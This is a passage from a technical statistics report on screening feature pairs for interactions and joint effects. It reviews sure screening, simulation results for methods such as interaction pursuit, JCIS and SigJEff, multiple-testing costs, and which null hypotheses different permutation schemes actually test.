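Qiao, Liu and Marron's SigJEff also scans every pair, but for joint effects. In genetics, *Rapid Testing of Gene-Gene Interactions in Genome-Wide Association Studies* uses a fast test to screen all pairs for interactions, then applies slower, more detailed models to the pairs that pass.

### The sure screening property

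Most of these methods come with a proof that, as the number of rows grows, the probability of keeping every truly important feature or pair approaches 1. This is called the sure screening property. It does not limit how many false pairs a method keeps, so even a method that discarded nothing would have it.

Useful methods discard most candidates, but most of the surviving pairs are still false. With 200 rows, Fan and colleagues kept 37 features, which form 666 pairs, in simulations where only one or two pairs were real. The final regression has to remove the false pairs, and the results depend heavily on which regression the analyst uses. In one of these simulations, the ordinary lasso left a median of 74.5 false terms in the model, while a method with an additional penalty left two.

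The property also depends on the true signals being strong enough. In the proofs for interaction pursuit and the Kendall filter, the smallest true score may shrink as the data grow, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. The cut-offs in these proofs involve unknown constants, so analysts usually keep a fixed number of candidates instead. A common choice is n divided by its natural logarithm, which is about 38 for 200 rows. If the data contain 50 true pairs, a list of 38 misses at least 12 of them.

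Reese and colleagues prove that JCIS can recover exactly the true pairs, but only if every other pair has a true score of zero. Without that condition, they guarantee only that the list will include the true pairs. Anzarmou and colleagues prove that true pairs will eventually outrank all others if a fixed gap separates the true scores of the two groups. Correlated features can violate both conditions because proxy pairs can also have high scores. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (Sanyal, 2026) uses groups of correlated features to search for important single features. Its sure-screening result covers one linear version of the method, under conditions on how well proxies cover the true features and how clearly correlations separate them.

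### How often the methods keep the true pair

Fan and colleagues tested interaction pursuit on simulated data with 200 rows and 2,000 independent features. They compared it with marginal screening, which kept up to 74 features based on their correlation with the outcome and then formed all pairs of them. The table shows how often each method kept every true pair in 100 simulations.

| Outcome, before noise | Heredity | Marginal screening | Interaction pursuit |
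|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 2x₅ + 3x₁x₅ | Strong | 100% | 97% |
| 2x₁ + 2x₁₀ + 3x₁x₅ | Weak | 9% | 88% |
| 2x₁₀ + 2x₁₅ + 3x₁x₅ | None | 2% | 93% |
| 3x₁x₅ + 3x₁₀x₁₅ | None | 0% | 59% |

Marginal screening worked slightly better when both members of the pair had main effects. It failed when only one had a main effect, because this version requires both features to pass the screen.

Reese and colleagues report an even larger difference with 200 rows and 1,000 features. The outcome was x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with no main effects and no noise. JCIS ranked both true pairs among its top five in all 100 simulations, while iFORM, which adds terms step by step under the heredity assumption, never did. When they added main effects for all four features and used 100 rows and 500 features, JCIS found both pairs in 84% of simulations and iFORM in 9%, so iFORM usually failed to find both pairs even when the heredity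 assumption held.

Another of their tests is less informative. They multiply two features coded 0 or 1 and describe the outcome as having no main effects, but with that coding each feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the outcome. A marginal ranking would easily find both features in 200 rows. Their result on real data was also modest. They used JCIS to help narrow 731,442 SNPs to 85 candidates for polycystic ovary syndrome, and the best pair among the 85 classified people with a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

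The Kendall filter did well in simulations with 200 rows and 500 features. In one simulation, the two classes had the same averages, but the correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other. The filter kept this pair 90% of the time and JCIS kept it 71% of the time. SODA, a method based on heredity, never kept it. When two features had a correlation of 0.8 in both classes and were unrelated to the outcome, neither the filter nor JCIS ever kept them.

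Anzarmou and colleagues also found weaknesses in JCIS. When the log odds were x₁x₂, both JCIS and the Kendall filter always kept the pair. When the log odds were 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, the filter still always kept it, but JCIS kept it only 5% of the time. This is probably because JCIS works with the outcome itself rather than the log odds. Strong main effects push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, where compression can cancel the interaction. The filter may have succeeded partly because main effects alone can raise its score. Replacing each feature with its exponential reduced JCIS's success rate to 9% or less in all four models they tried. The filter's results did not change, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the values.

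Interaction pursuit also did much worse in a harder test by Zhou and colleagues, which used 500 rows, 5,000 independent features, ten main effects and ten interactions. The table shows the average share of the ten interactions that each method kept at the lowest noise level.

| Method | Strong heredity | Weak heredity | No heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction pursuit | 73% | 3% | 3% |
| SSI, keeping 499 pairs | 98% | 90% | 89% |
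| BOLT-SSI, keeping 499 pairs | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| BOLT-SSI, keeping 5,000 pairs | 64% | 38% | 62% |

These results probably differ from the earlier ones because each interaction was weaker. The true interaction produced 43% of the outcome's variance in the third model tested by Fan and colleagues, while each interaction here produced about 7% without heredity.

BOLT-SSI's poor results with the shorter list suggest that sorting features into levels discards a lot of information. Splitting two unrelated normal variables at their medians makes the variance of their estimated correlation π²/4, or about 2.5, times as large, because the split leaves only a two-by-two table of counts. Zhou and colleagues calculate an increase of only 10% to 21%, but the formula they use applies to Kendall's tau calculated from the full ranking of the rows.

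Heredity-based methods can still outperform a direct search for pairs. Zhou and colleagues compared complete procedures on 1,000 rows, with a lasso run after BOLT-SSI. Under weak heredity, a heredity-based method called RAMP found all ten interactions, while BOLT-SSI found 62%. Without heredity, RAMP found none and BOLT-SSI found 93%. Under strong heredity, where RAMP should have had an advantage, it found only 16%, compared with 98% for BOLT-SSI.

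### The cost of each order with 1,000 features

With 1,000 features, an analyst who tests every pair has to divide the 0.05 cut-off among 499,500 pairs. If the analyst first keeps the 50 features with the strongest main effects, only 1,225 pairs remain. Pairing each of those 50 with every other feature, as weak heredity allows, gives 48,725 pairs.

The table below is for one interaction that is just strong enough for the smallest search to detect 80% of the time if both of its features pass the first stage. The figures assume a normally distributed test statistic.

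| Search | Pair tests | p-value cut-off | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs among 50 features | 1,225 | 0.00004 | 80% if both members survive |
| The 50 features paired with all others | 48,725 | 0.000001 | 52% if at least one member survives |
| Every pair | 499,500 | 0.0000001 | 35% |

Raising the full search's chance of detection to 80% would take about 56% more rows, but the full search doesn't depend on main effects. If neither feature is associated with the outcome on its own, each has about a 1 in 20 chance of being among the 50, and both are included about once in 400 attempts. The smallest search then has an overall chance of detection of about 0.2%, compared with 35% for the full search.

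Marginal-first screening is better than the full search if both members of the pair survive the screen more than 44% of the time, which requires each to survive about two-thirds of the time if their chances are independent. With 500 rows, the product of the features in this example would have a correlation of about 0.22 with the outcome. Weaker correlations of about 0.11 between the individual features and the outcome would be enough for marginal-first screening to match the full search. The full search is better when main effects are weaker than this or cancel out, and when missing such a pair would have serious consequences.

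Millstein (2013), in *Screening-testing approaches for gene-gene and gene-environment interactions using independent statistics*, explains that an analyst can screen and test on the same data and still use the smaller correction if the screening statistic is independent of the final test. Main-effect and interaction tests can meet this condition. But an analyst who keeps the 1,225 pairs with the highest interaction scores, then tests them for interaction on the same rows, must still correct for all 499,500 pairs. Testing them on new rows would justify the smaller correction, but the analyst would have to collect or set aside those rows.

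A compromise is to test every candidate but apply stricter cut-offs to those that look less promising. *Two-stage penalized regression screening to detect biomarker-treatment interactions in randomized clinical trials* describes a version that finds which biomarkers alter a treatment's effect. This version allots half of the permitted error to the strongest group of biomarkers, a quarter to the next group, which is twice as large, and so on. A biomarker with a weak main effect can still qualify if its interaction is strong enough.

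Ignoring how many pairs were tested can make weak evidence look convincing. Anzarmou and colleagues analysed colon-cancer data with 62 samples and 2,000 genes. They dropped the 20% of genes that varied least, scored every pair of the remaining 1,600, and reported p-values of 0.00003 or less for the leading pairs. But 1,600 genes form 1,279,200 pairs, and about 38 of those would have p-values that low by chance.

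Computing time is a smaller obstacle at this scale. Anzarmou and colleagues scored all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features in about 14 seconds, using 200 rows. Zhou and colleagues consider SSI practical for 1,000 to 10,000 features and recommend the faster approximation beyond that. Audits often involve far fewer features. An auditor who asks only about the fitted model can usually make up for the stricter cut-off by running the model on more rows, while a scientist asking about the data-generating process needs new measurements.

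## A permutation test for joint effects, step by step

Even an auditor with time to score every pair has to decide which scores are too high to be chance. SigJEff ("significance test of joint effect"), by Qiao and colleagues, combines a search over pairs with a permutation test. It is for outcomes with two classes, such as repaid and defaulted loans.

### The procedure

SigJEff first scores every pair. Let δ hold the differences between the two classes' means on features i and j, and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies inside a class and how closely the two vary together. The score is

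m = δ′Σ⁻¹δ,

the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes. For a single feature, this is the squared difference in means, measured in standard deviations. For two features, it is the largest such value that any weighted sum of the two can reach.

SigJEff then splits the features into disjoint pairs. It picks the highest-scoring pair, sets both features aside, and repeats with the remaining features until it has used them all. With 500 features, it calculates 124,750 scores and keeps 250 pairs. This leaves far fewer pairs to test and makes the tests less correlated. However, each feature appears only once, so if x₁ works equally well with x₂ and x₃, the list shows only one of those pairs. *Applications of gene pair methods in clinical research* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2002 method by Bø that already removed both genes after each pick, though it used a different score.

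Finally, SigJEff shuffles the class labels 1,000 times and recalculates m for the 250 chosen pairs. A pair's p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher score. A strong pair may outscore all 1,000 shuffles and get a p-value of 0, so Qiao and colleagues offer two alternatives that fit a normal curve to the shuffled scores. One uses their mean and standard deviation, and the other their median and median absolute deviation. The analyst sorts the pairs by p-value and keeps as many as the false discovery rate or the research budget allows.

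### How correlation makes a pair strong

Suppose that both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, that their means differ between the classes by a and b, and that their within-class correlation is r. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

m = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²).

The table shows the score for three combinations of shifts.

| Correlation r | Equal shifts (d and d) | Opposite shifts (d and −d) | One shift (d and 0) |
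|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 10d² | 1.1d² | 2.8d² |
| 0 | 2d² | 2d² | d² |
| 0.8 | 1.1d² | 10d² | 2.8d² |

The easiest way to understand the score of 10d² is to add the two features. The class means of the sum differ by 2d. With a correlation of −0.8, a high value of one feature usually comes with a low value of the other, so most of the noise cancels and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r = 0.4. The score is then (2d)²/0.4 = 10d². If d is 0.5 and the features are normally distributed, the best classifier that uses one feature is wrong 40% of the time. Using both features lowers the error to 36% if they are uncorrelated and to 21% if their correlation is −0.8.

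The formula can also be written as

m = a² + (b − ra)²/(1 − r²).

The first term is the score from x₁ alone, and the second is the amount x₂ adds. x₂ adds nothing only when b = ra, which means its shift matches the one predicted by its correlation with x₁. A feature can therefore raise the score even if it has no shift, as the last column of the table shows.

### A joint effect without an interaction

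A pair of features can have a strong joint effect without an interaction. If the features are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix in both classes, the log odds of belonging to one class are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. For equal shifts, each weight is d/(1 + r), or 5d when r is −0.8. Raising x₁ by one unit then changes the log odds by 5d whatever the value of x₂, so the pair has a strong joint effect but no interaction on that scale. Qiao and colleagues also say that selecting joint effects differs from selecting interactions, and that their distance implicitly assumes a linear boundary between the classes.

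SigJEff can also miss a true interaction completely. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂, with inputs of +1 or −1, each input averages zero in both classes. The differences in means are zero, so m is zero, even though the two inputs together determine the class.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example of a joint effect that is easy to check by hand. Doing homework adds 4 points to a student's exam score, and attending a review session adds 2. The two effects are additive, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session.

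| | Skipped the session | Attended the session |
|---|---|---|
| Did homework | 4 points (37.5% of students) | 6 points (12.5%) |
| Did no homework | 0 points (12.5%) | 2 points (37.5%) |

Students who attended and students who didn't both average 3 points, so attendance alone explains none of the variance in points. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the 3 units of variance, and the two features together explain all 3.

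König and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on about 6,500 wines. Residual sugar had a correlation of −0.03 with quality overall, but the correlation averaged 0.17 within bands of similar density. Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines had lower ratings, which partly hid sugar's positive association with quality in the full data.

To separate the effect of interaction from that of correlation, auditors can compare a full model with the best additive model. The interaction contributes the extra variance that the full model explains. The rest of the difference between what the features explain together and the sum of what they explain separately comes from correlation. In the exam example, the interaction contributes 0 and correlation contributes 0.75. Separating the two matters because they can cancel. For the outcome x₁ + x₂ + √6x₁x₂, with normal features and a correlation of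 0.5, each feature explains half of the variance alone and the two explain all of it together. Two uncorrelated features that don't interact can give the same figures.

### What an audit gains, and how it can be misled

Testing pairs of features for joint effects can find a feature that the model uses but a single-feature ranking drops. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Feature x₁ is the class plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise alone. A model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ recovers the class perfectly, although x₂ has no relation to the class. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

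Wilming and colleagues also work out the best classifier when the two features share only part of their noise. If the noise is equally spread in both features and has a correlation of 0.8, the weight on x₂ is −0.8 times the weight on x₁. The model relies on x₂, but the covariance between x₂ and the model's output is zero. A ranking by correlation would therefore drop x₂ even if the auditor used the model's predictions instead of the true classes. Permutation importance and partial dependence would keep it, so SigJEff's advantage is over rankings that compare each feature separately with the outcome.

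Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor should count as important. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the outcome, so they treat any credit given to x₂ as an error. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take the same view and propose a method that reduces such credit. *Classification with Ultrahigh-Dimensional Features* (2016) takes the opposite approach and presents a search for features that are "marginally uninformative but jointly informative". In an audit of the fitted model, x₂ belongs in the report, but listing it would mislead a scientist looking for genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people.

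The auditor risks reporting an interaction where none exists. Suppose a lender's model computes log odds of default from 5d(x₁ + x₂), and the auditor reads the pair's high score as an interaction. The auditor would then suggest that lowering x₁ helps some applicants more than others, depending on x₂, when in log odds it helps all of them equally. The auditor could catch this by changing x₁ at several values of x₂ and comparing the resulting changes in log odds.

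### The evidence for SigJEff

Qiao and colleagues simulated 100 observations, 50 from each class, with either 500 or 5,000 features. They compared SigJEff with the lasso and with SAM, a popular method that tests genes one at a time. In their main setting, neighbouring features had a correlation of −0.8. The first 50 features had higher means in one class, with the difference shrinking from feature 1 to feature 50. The remaining features did not differ between classes.

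Features 22 and 23 show what the method is meant to find. Tested separately, they had p-values of 0.23 and 0.425. When they were plotted against each other, one class lay towards the lower left and the other towards the upper right. SigJEff ranked this pair 16th, while neither feature was in SAM's top 50. In that run, Qiao and colleagues list 16 features with true class differences among SigJEff's top 50, compared with 10 among SAM's.

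The advantage held over 100 runs. With 500 features, SigJEff found more of the true features than SAM at every list length, and more than the lasso in lists shorter than 16. With 5,000 features, it beat both methods at every length. But this setting suits SigJEff unusually well, because every shift has the same sign and neighbours are negatively correlated, as in the 10d² cell of the table above. If the correlation between neighbours had been 0.8, pairing them would have added almost nothing.

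The advantage was smaller in a second setting, where only 4 of the 45 pairs in each block of ten features were directly correlated. In a third, all features were independent, and SigJEff and SAM performed almost identically. The formula implies this because m is then a² + b², so the best pairs consist of the strongest single features. Qiao and colleagues conclude that an analyst may lose little by searching for pairs when there are no joint effects to find. The main drawback was SigJEff's computing time, which averaged 157 to 251 seconds per run with 5,000 features, compared with about 0.2 seconds for SAM.

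They also applied SigJEff to 37 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, to separate the 11 whose tumours had a mutation in the gene IDH1 from the 26 without one. They first dropped genes that varied little, without using the class labels, which left 4,280 of the 11,338 genes. A classifier trained on SigJEff's genes had lower cross-validation error than one trained on SAM's, but both error rates were roughly between 4% and 8%, so the difference amounts to one or two patients.

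Qiao and colleagues also appear to have selected the genes using all 37 patients before cross-validating the classifier. Lai, Reinders and colleagues explain in *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) that this makes error rates look too low, because the patients used to test the classifier have already influenced the choice of genes. The bias is probably larger when searching millions of pairs than when ranking single genes.

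When Lai and colleagues kept gene selection separate from checking, choosing genes one at a time gave better results than multivariate methods in five of seven cancer datasets, though some of the differences were small. A simple pair method did best in the other two. Bø's pair method did significantly worse than the best method in most of the datasets. Lai and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small to reliably detect any joint patterns.

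### Choosing and testing pairs with the same labels

SigJEff's p-values have a more basic problem. The criticism below is this report's own analysis of the published algorithm, not Qiao and colleagues', and it relies on standard approximations.

SigJEff chooses its pairs using the real labels but does not repeat the search on the shuffled ones. With 500 features, the top pair is the best of 124,750, but the test compares its score only with the same pair's scores on shuffled labels. In almost every shuffled dataset, some other pair would have scored higher, but SigJEff never scores it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it "double dipping".

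The effect is large. Suppose 500 independent features are unrelated to the class. The best pair will roughly combine the two largest chance differences, which are typically about 3.2 and 2.9 standard errors. A pair named in advance would score that high in about one shuffle in 12,000. So usually none of the 1,000 shuffles would match it, and SigJEff would give pure noise a p-value of 0.

The same difficulty applies to features 22 and 23, even though their class differences are real. Their separate p-values imply mean differences of about 0.24 and 0.16 standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.8, the formula gives a score of about 0.41, compared with 0.08 without correlation. A standard test of this one pair would give a p-value of about 0.008, which would be good evidence if the analyst had named the pair beforehand. But about 1,000 of 124,750 unrelated pairs would have p-values that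 low by chance. Consistent with this, eight of the 15 pairs ranked above features 22 and 23 in the published ranking consist entirely of features with no class difference.

The normal-curve p-values are even less reliable. For normally distributed features, the shuffled scores approximately follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer right tail than a normal curve. If the curve is fitted using the mean and standard deviation, a score that one shuffle in 1,000 would exceed gets a p-value of about 2 in a billion. The median-based version, which Qiao and colleagues used for the glioblastoma data, gives an even smaller p-value.

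Reusing the labels can also explain why SigJEff's estimated false discovery rate was always zero in the same data. Qiao and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of better error control, and suggest that it may instead reflect the two methods' different ways of estimating the rate. SigJEff counts how many of the chosen pairs exceed a cut-off in each shuffle, and bases the expected number of false findings on the median count. Pairs chosen for their high real scores seldom score that high after shuffling, so the median can easily be zero. With 500 unrelated features, the estimate would typically be zero for the first three or so pairs, even though all of them would be false.

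The simplest fix is to repeat the whole search after every shuffle and compare the best real pair with the best pair from each shuffle. For 500 features and 1,000 shuffles, this means computing about 125 million scores instead of 250,000, which is manageable because each score takes only a few arithmetic operations. The widely used Westfall–Young method, analysed in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), works this way. It sets its cut-off from the smallest p-value in each shuffle and allows for dependence between tests.

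Another fix is to choose pairs on some rows and test them on others, as Gao and Sun do for pairs in trained models. In simulations of a related problem, *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) found that testing interactions on the data used to select them, without correction, gave invalid results in most settings. Splitting the data often left too few rows for the tests. A third approach, selective inference, uses all the rows but compares the statistic only with values that would have led to the same selection. Until recently, experts had to work out those values separately for each algorithm, a step that *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) aims to automate.

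None of this undermines the simulated rankings, because Qiao and colleagues judged them against the known true features, not by their p-values. The p-values also have little influence on the order. For normally distributed features, every pair has the same distribution of shuffled scores, whatever its correlation, so sorting by p-value gives nearly the same order as sorting by distance. An auditor with time to investigate 20 pairs can reasonably start at the top of SigJEff's list, but should not call those pairs significant.

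### The marginal filter in the fast version

For 5,000 features, Qiao and colleagues use a faster version of the search. It sorts the features by their individual t statistics and starts with the top 200. It chooses the best pair among these, replaces that pair with the next two features in the list, and repeats. This requires about 973,000 scores instead of 12.5 million. It assumes that the best pair in any group of features lies among the 200 with the largest individual differences.

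That assumption brings back the marginal ranking that SigJEff was meant to improve on. Suppose that features 22 and 23 kept their individual p-values in a dataset of 5,000 features, where they would rank at about 1,150 and 2,150. The search considers 200 features at a time and removes two each round, so feature 22 would enter after roughly 475 rounds and feature 23 after roughly 975. Feature 22 would probably be paired with another feature long before feature 23 entered, and SigJEff would then never score the two together. The fast version can still find pairs whose members each show a moderate difference, which may be why it did well in the simulations.

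The showcase pair in the glioblastoma analysis is hard to reconcile with the fast version, which Qiao and colleagues say they used with 200 starting genes. The pair joins gene 3169, with an individual p-value of 0.003, to gene 2828, with a p-value of 0.828. About 3,500 or more of the 4,280 genes should rank ahead of gene 2828, so it would enter the search only after some 1,650 rounds. Gene 3169 would have been in the search from the start and, despite being one of the strongest genes, would have had to remain unpaired until then. The paper does not explain how the search found this pair, which SigJEff ranked fourth.

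## Which hypothesis each way of shuffling data tests

Repeating SigJEff's whole search after every shuffle would correct for the number of pairs tested. But shuffling the class labels removes main effects as well as interactions, so a pair with main effects and no interaction could still pass.

Two null hypotheses matter for pairs of features. Under the complete null, neither feature is related to the outcome, alone or together. Under the no-interaction null, both features may have main effects, but those effects are additive on the chosen scale. The complete null is easy to simulate by shuffling, but the no-interaction null is much harder because the new data must keep the main effects and lose only the interaction.

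### Shuffling the outcomes

Suppose a lender has records on 400 past borrowers, 100 for each combination of two yes-or-no features. The table shows the share who defaulted.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the risk by 0.6 whatever the value of x₂, and x₂ has no effect. The interaction is therefore zero on both the probability and log-odds scales.

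The chi-squared statistic is one way to score the pair. It measures how far the default counts in the four groups are from the 50 expected if neither feature mattered. Here it is 144. After the analyst shuffles the default labels, the statistic averages about 3 and exceeds 16 only about once in 1,000 shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the p-value would be 0.001, the lowest possible. The test correctly rejects the complete null, but all the evidence comes from x₁. Every pair that includes x₁ would pass, even if the other feature were irrelevant.

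*A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods* (Edwards, Turner and colleagues, 2010) discusses a similar result from a study of late-onset Alzheimer's disease. The study used multifactor dimensionality reduction (MDR), which labels each combination of genotypes as high-risk or low-risk according to its ratio of cases to controls, then checks how well those labels predict disease in held-out data. Every two-gene and three-gene model that included APOE, a gene with a strong main effect on the disease, passed the label-shuffling test. But regression found no significant interaction in any of these models after correction for multiple tests.

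The choice of null hypothesis can change a p-value by a very large amount. In *Discovering Pair-Wise Genetic Interactions*, Ignac, Skupin and colleagues (2014) studied how well 374 offspring of two yeast strains formed spores. They scored pairs of genetic markers for interaction and calculated p-values with four increasingly strict permutation tests, the last of which allows for main effects.

| Pair of markers | Main effects | Loosest test | Strictest test |
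|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 and 10.14 | Both strong | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| 7.9 and 13.6 | Both strong | Below 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 |
| 9.7 and 14.11 | Neither | Below 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Markers 7.9 and 13.6 both affect spore formation, but the strictest test gives no sign that they interact. The third pair passes both tests. When neither feature has a main effect, the two null hypotheses are the same, so label shuffling is a sound test of interaction for such pairs.

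### Why no shuffle tests an interaction exactly

A permutation test is exact if, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled dataset is as likely to occur as the real one. That requires swapping outcomes only between people with the same risk. In the table above, borrowers with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 have different risks, so swapping their outcomes produces data that would almost never occur under the no-interaction null.

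The analyst could shuffle outcomes only among borrowers with the same value of x₁. *A fast non-parametric test of association for multiple traits* explains that this gives an exact test of one factor when the other has an effect. But the shuffle keeps the main effect of x₁ and removes that of x₂, so it tests whether x₂ has any effect among borrowers with the same x₁, not whether x₁ and x₂ interact.

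To keep both main effects, the analyst would have to shuffle only among borrowers who share both values. That would leave the number of defaults in each of the four groups unchanged, so every shuffled score would equal the real one and the p-value would always be 1.

Bůžková, Lumley and Rice (2011) conclude in *Permutation and parametric bootstrap tests for gene—gene and gene—environment interactions* that exact permutation tests of interaction are usually not possible in genetic association studies. Zhang, Long and Ott (2014) restate their argument in *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants*. Shuffling the outcomes makes them independent of both features, but the null hypothesis of no interaction allows them to depend on both.

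Zhang and colleagues offer a partial solution for genome-wide searches. They shuffle each person's outcome together with the feature that has the strongest main effect and leave the other features in place. This preserves that effect, and they report a false discovery rate about ten times lower than with ordinary label shuffling. However, the shuffle removes the main effect of the other feature in a pair, so a pair with two main effects and no interaction could still pass.

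### Shuffling outcomes but scoring only the interaction

An approximate test may be good enough. Edwards and colleagues still shuffle the disease labels but change the score. After each shuffle, they repeat the MDR search, fit a regression to the best model, and record how much an interaction term improves the fit (the likelihood-ratio statistic). They then compare the statistic from the real data with those from the shuffled data.

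Repeating the search is essential. Testing MDR's best model with ordinary regression on the same data produced false interactions in 46% of case-control datasets and 39% of family datasets, at a 5% cut-off. For pairs chosen at random, the rate was about 5%. The version that repeats the search lowered the case-control rate to 4.9% and the family rate to 5.6%.

Those last simulations contained no genetic effects, so they checked the test only under the complete null. In other simulations, which had main effects but no interactions, the interaction version gave one significant result in 800 datasets, compared with 591 for the ordinary label-shuffling tests. A test with a false-positive rate of 5% would have given about 40, so the interaction version seems to be too strict when main effects are strong. This is probably because the search picks a pair for its main effects in the real data, but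 in the shuffled data it picks a pair for its chance patterns, which often resemble interactions.

With a different interaction score, label shuffling can be far too lenient. Suppose 2,000 borrowers may have two warning flags on their records.

| Flags on record | Borrowers | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,700 | 2% |
| First only | 100 | 25% |
| Second only | 100 | 25% |
| Both | 100 | 48% |

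Each flag adds 23 percentage points, so the interaction is zero on the probability scale. To estimate it, an analyst takes the observed risk with both flags, subtracts the two risks with one flag, and adds the risk with neither. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.079, nearly all of which comes from the three small groups. Shuffling the labels gives every group the overall risk of 6.6%. Default counts vary much less at that risk than at 25% or 48%, so the shuffled estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.043. An analyst who set a 5% cut-off from them would falsely report an interaction about 28% of the time.

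In large samples, the analyst can largely fix this by dividing each estimate by its own standard error, recalculated after every shuffle. The ratio has nearly the same distribution whether or not there are main effects. The likelihood-ratio statistic does too, which helps explain why Edwards and colleagues could keep shuffling labels. Bůžková and colleagues also say that validity in large samples depends on the choice of statistic.

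Researchers still shuffle outcomes when testing interactions. *Analysis of microbiome high-dimensional experimental design data using generalized linear models* (2025) does so for both main effects and interactions. *Interaction models matter* (2024), which presents a fast method for finding gene interactions, recalculates the interaction coefficient itself after each shuffle. Unless the analyst also divides the coefficient by its standard error, strong main effects could distort the p-values, as they did for the 2,000 borrowers.

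### Shuffling each feature within outcome classes

Greene, Himmelstein and colleagues (2010) shuffle the features instead of the outcomes in *Enabling Personal Genomics with an Explicit Test of Epistasis* (epistasis is geneticists' word for interaction between genes). They separate cases from controls, then shuffle each feature's column separately within each group.

This shuffle keeps the main effects. In the first table of borrowers, 160 of the 200 defaulters have x₁ = 1, and 160 still do after the shuffle. But the shuffle changes which values of x₁ and x₂ occur together in the same person, and an interaction depends on those combinations.

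Greene and colleagues combined the test with MDR and simulated 20 independent SNPs, two of which affected the disease only through an interaction. The table shows how often MDR picked the correct pair and the result was significant at the 5% level. The columns give the heritability, here the share of variation in disease due to the pair.

| People | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
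| 400 | 22% | 65% | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| 800 | 51% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are within about one percentage point of those for ordinary label shuffling, which is unsurprising because the simulated pairs had no main effects for the new test to allow for. Greene and colleagues measured a false-positive rate between 4% and 7%, but they used data whose labels they had shuffled, so the complete null was again true. A more useful check used simulated data in which disease depended only on smoking, and the test reported an interaction in 6% of those datasets.

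They also reanalysed a study of 355 people with bladder cancer and 559 without. The best MDR model combined smoking with two SNPs in XPD, a DNA-repair gene, and predicted disease with about 64% accuracy. Ordinary label shuffling gave a p-value below 0.001, but smoking alone might have explained that result. The explicit test gave a p-value of 0.005. Its shuffled accuracies centred above 50% because the shuffling preserved the effect of smoking.

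The test has a stricter null hypothesis than the absence of interaction. Shuffling the columns separately makes the features independent of each other within each class. A classifier that assumes this independence is called naive Bayes, and for two features its log odds are

log odds = log(π₁/π₀) + log[p₁(x₁)/p₀(x₁)] + log[p₁(x₂)/p₀(x₂)].

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of cases and controls, and p₁ and p₀ are the frequencies of a feature's value among cases and controls. A naive Bayes model has a separate term for each feature, so it has no interaction in log odds. However, many models without interactions are not naive Bayes models, because their features are correlated within the classes. The test can reject its null because of this correlation alone.

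The earlier pair of normal features has equal shifts of half a standard deviation, a correlation of −0.8 in each class, and no interaction in log odds. The within-class shuffle removes the correlation and lowers the best classifier's accuracy from 79% to 64%, so with enough data, a test based on accuracy would indicate an interaction. With a correlation of +0.8, the shuffle would instead raise accuracy from 60% to 64%, and the test could miss a real interaction.

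Features that are independent in the whole population can cause the same trouble. In the earlier Kendall filter example, two features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and borrowers default whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. The features are correlated within each class, but a model of the log odds needs no interaction between them. The best classifier is right every time on the real data and 83% of the time after the shuffle.

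The main simulations by Greene and colleagues used independent SNPs, so they show little about the effect of correlation. The two SNPs in the bladder-cancer data are in the same gene, and people often inherit nearby SNPs together, so correlation may have contributed to the p-value of 0.005.

### Comparing correlations between classes

*A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (Simon and Tibshirani, 2018) tests whether the correlation between two features differs between two classes. A correlation that is the same in both classes does not count as an interaction.

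Their reasoning starts from features that are normally distributed within each class. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations in the two classes, and let s and t be the standard deviations of the two features, with the same subscripts. For a model of just these two features, the interaction coefficient in log odds is

γ = r₁/[s₁t₁(1 − r₁²)] − r₂/[s₂t₂(1 − r₂²)].

If each feature has the same standard deviation in both classes, γ is zero exactly when r₁ equals r₂. This test therefore has no interaction to detect in the pair with a correlation of −0.8 in both classes, which could give a misleading result in the explicit test of epistasis.

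The test also misses some real interactions in log odds. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in both classes, but one feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the first class and 1 in the second, while the other feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both. Then γ is −0.33. Simon and Tibshirani exclude such cases because the change in spread involves only one feature, and they consider it misleading to call that an interaction between two. An auditor who wants to know about every departure from additivity might disagree with this exclusion.

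The test statistic is

T = arctanh(r₁) − arctanh(r₂),

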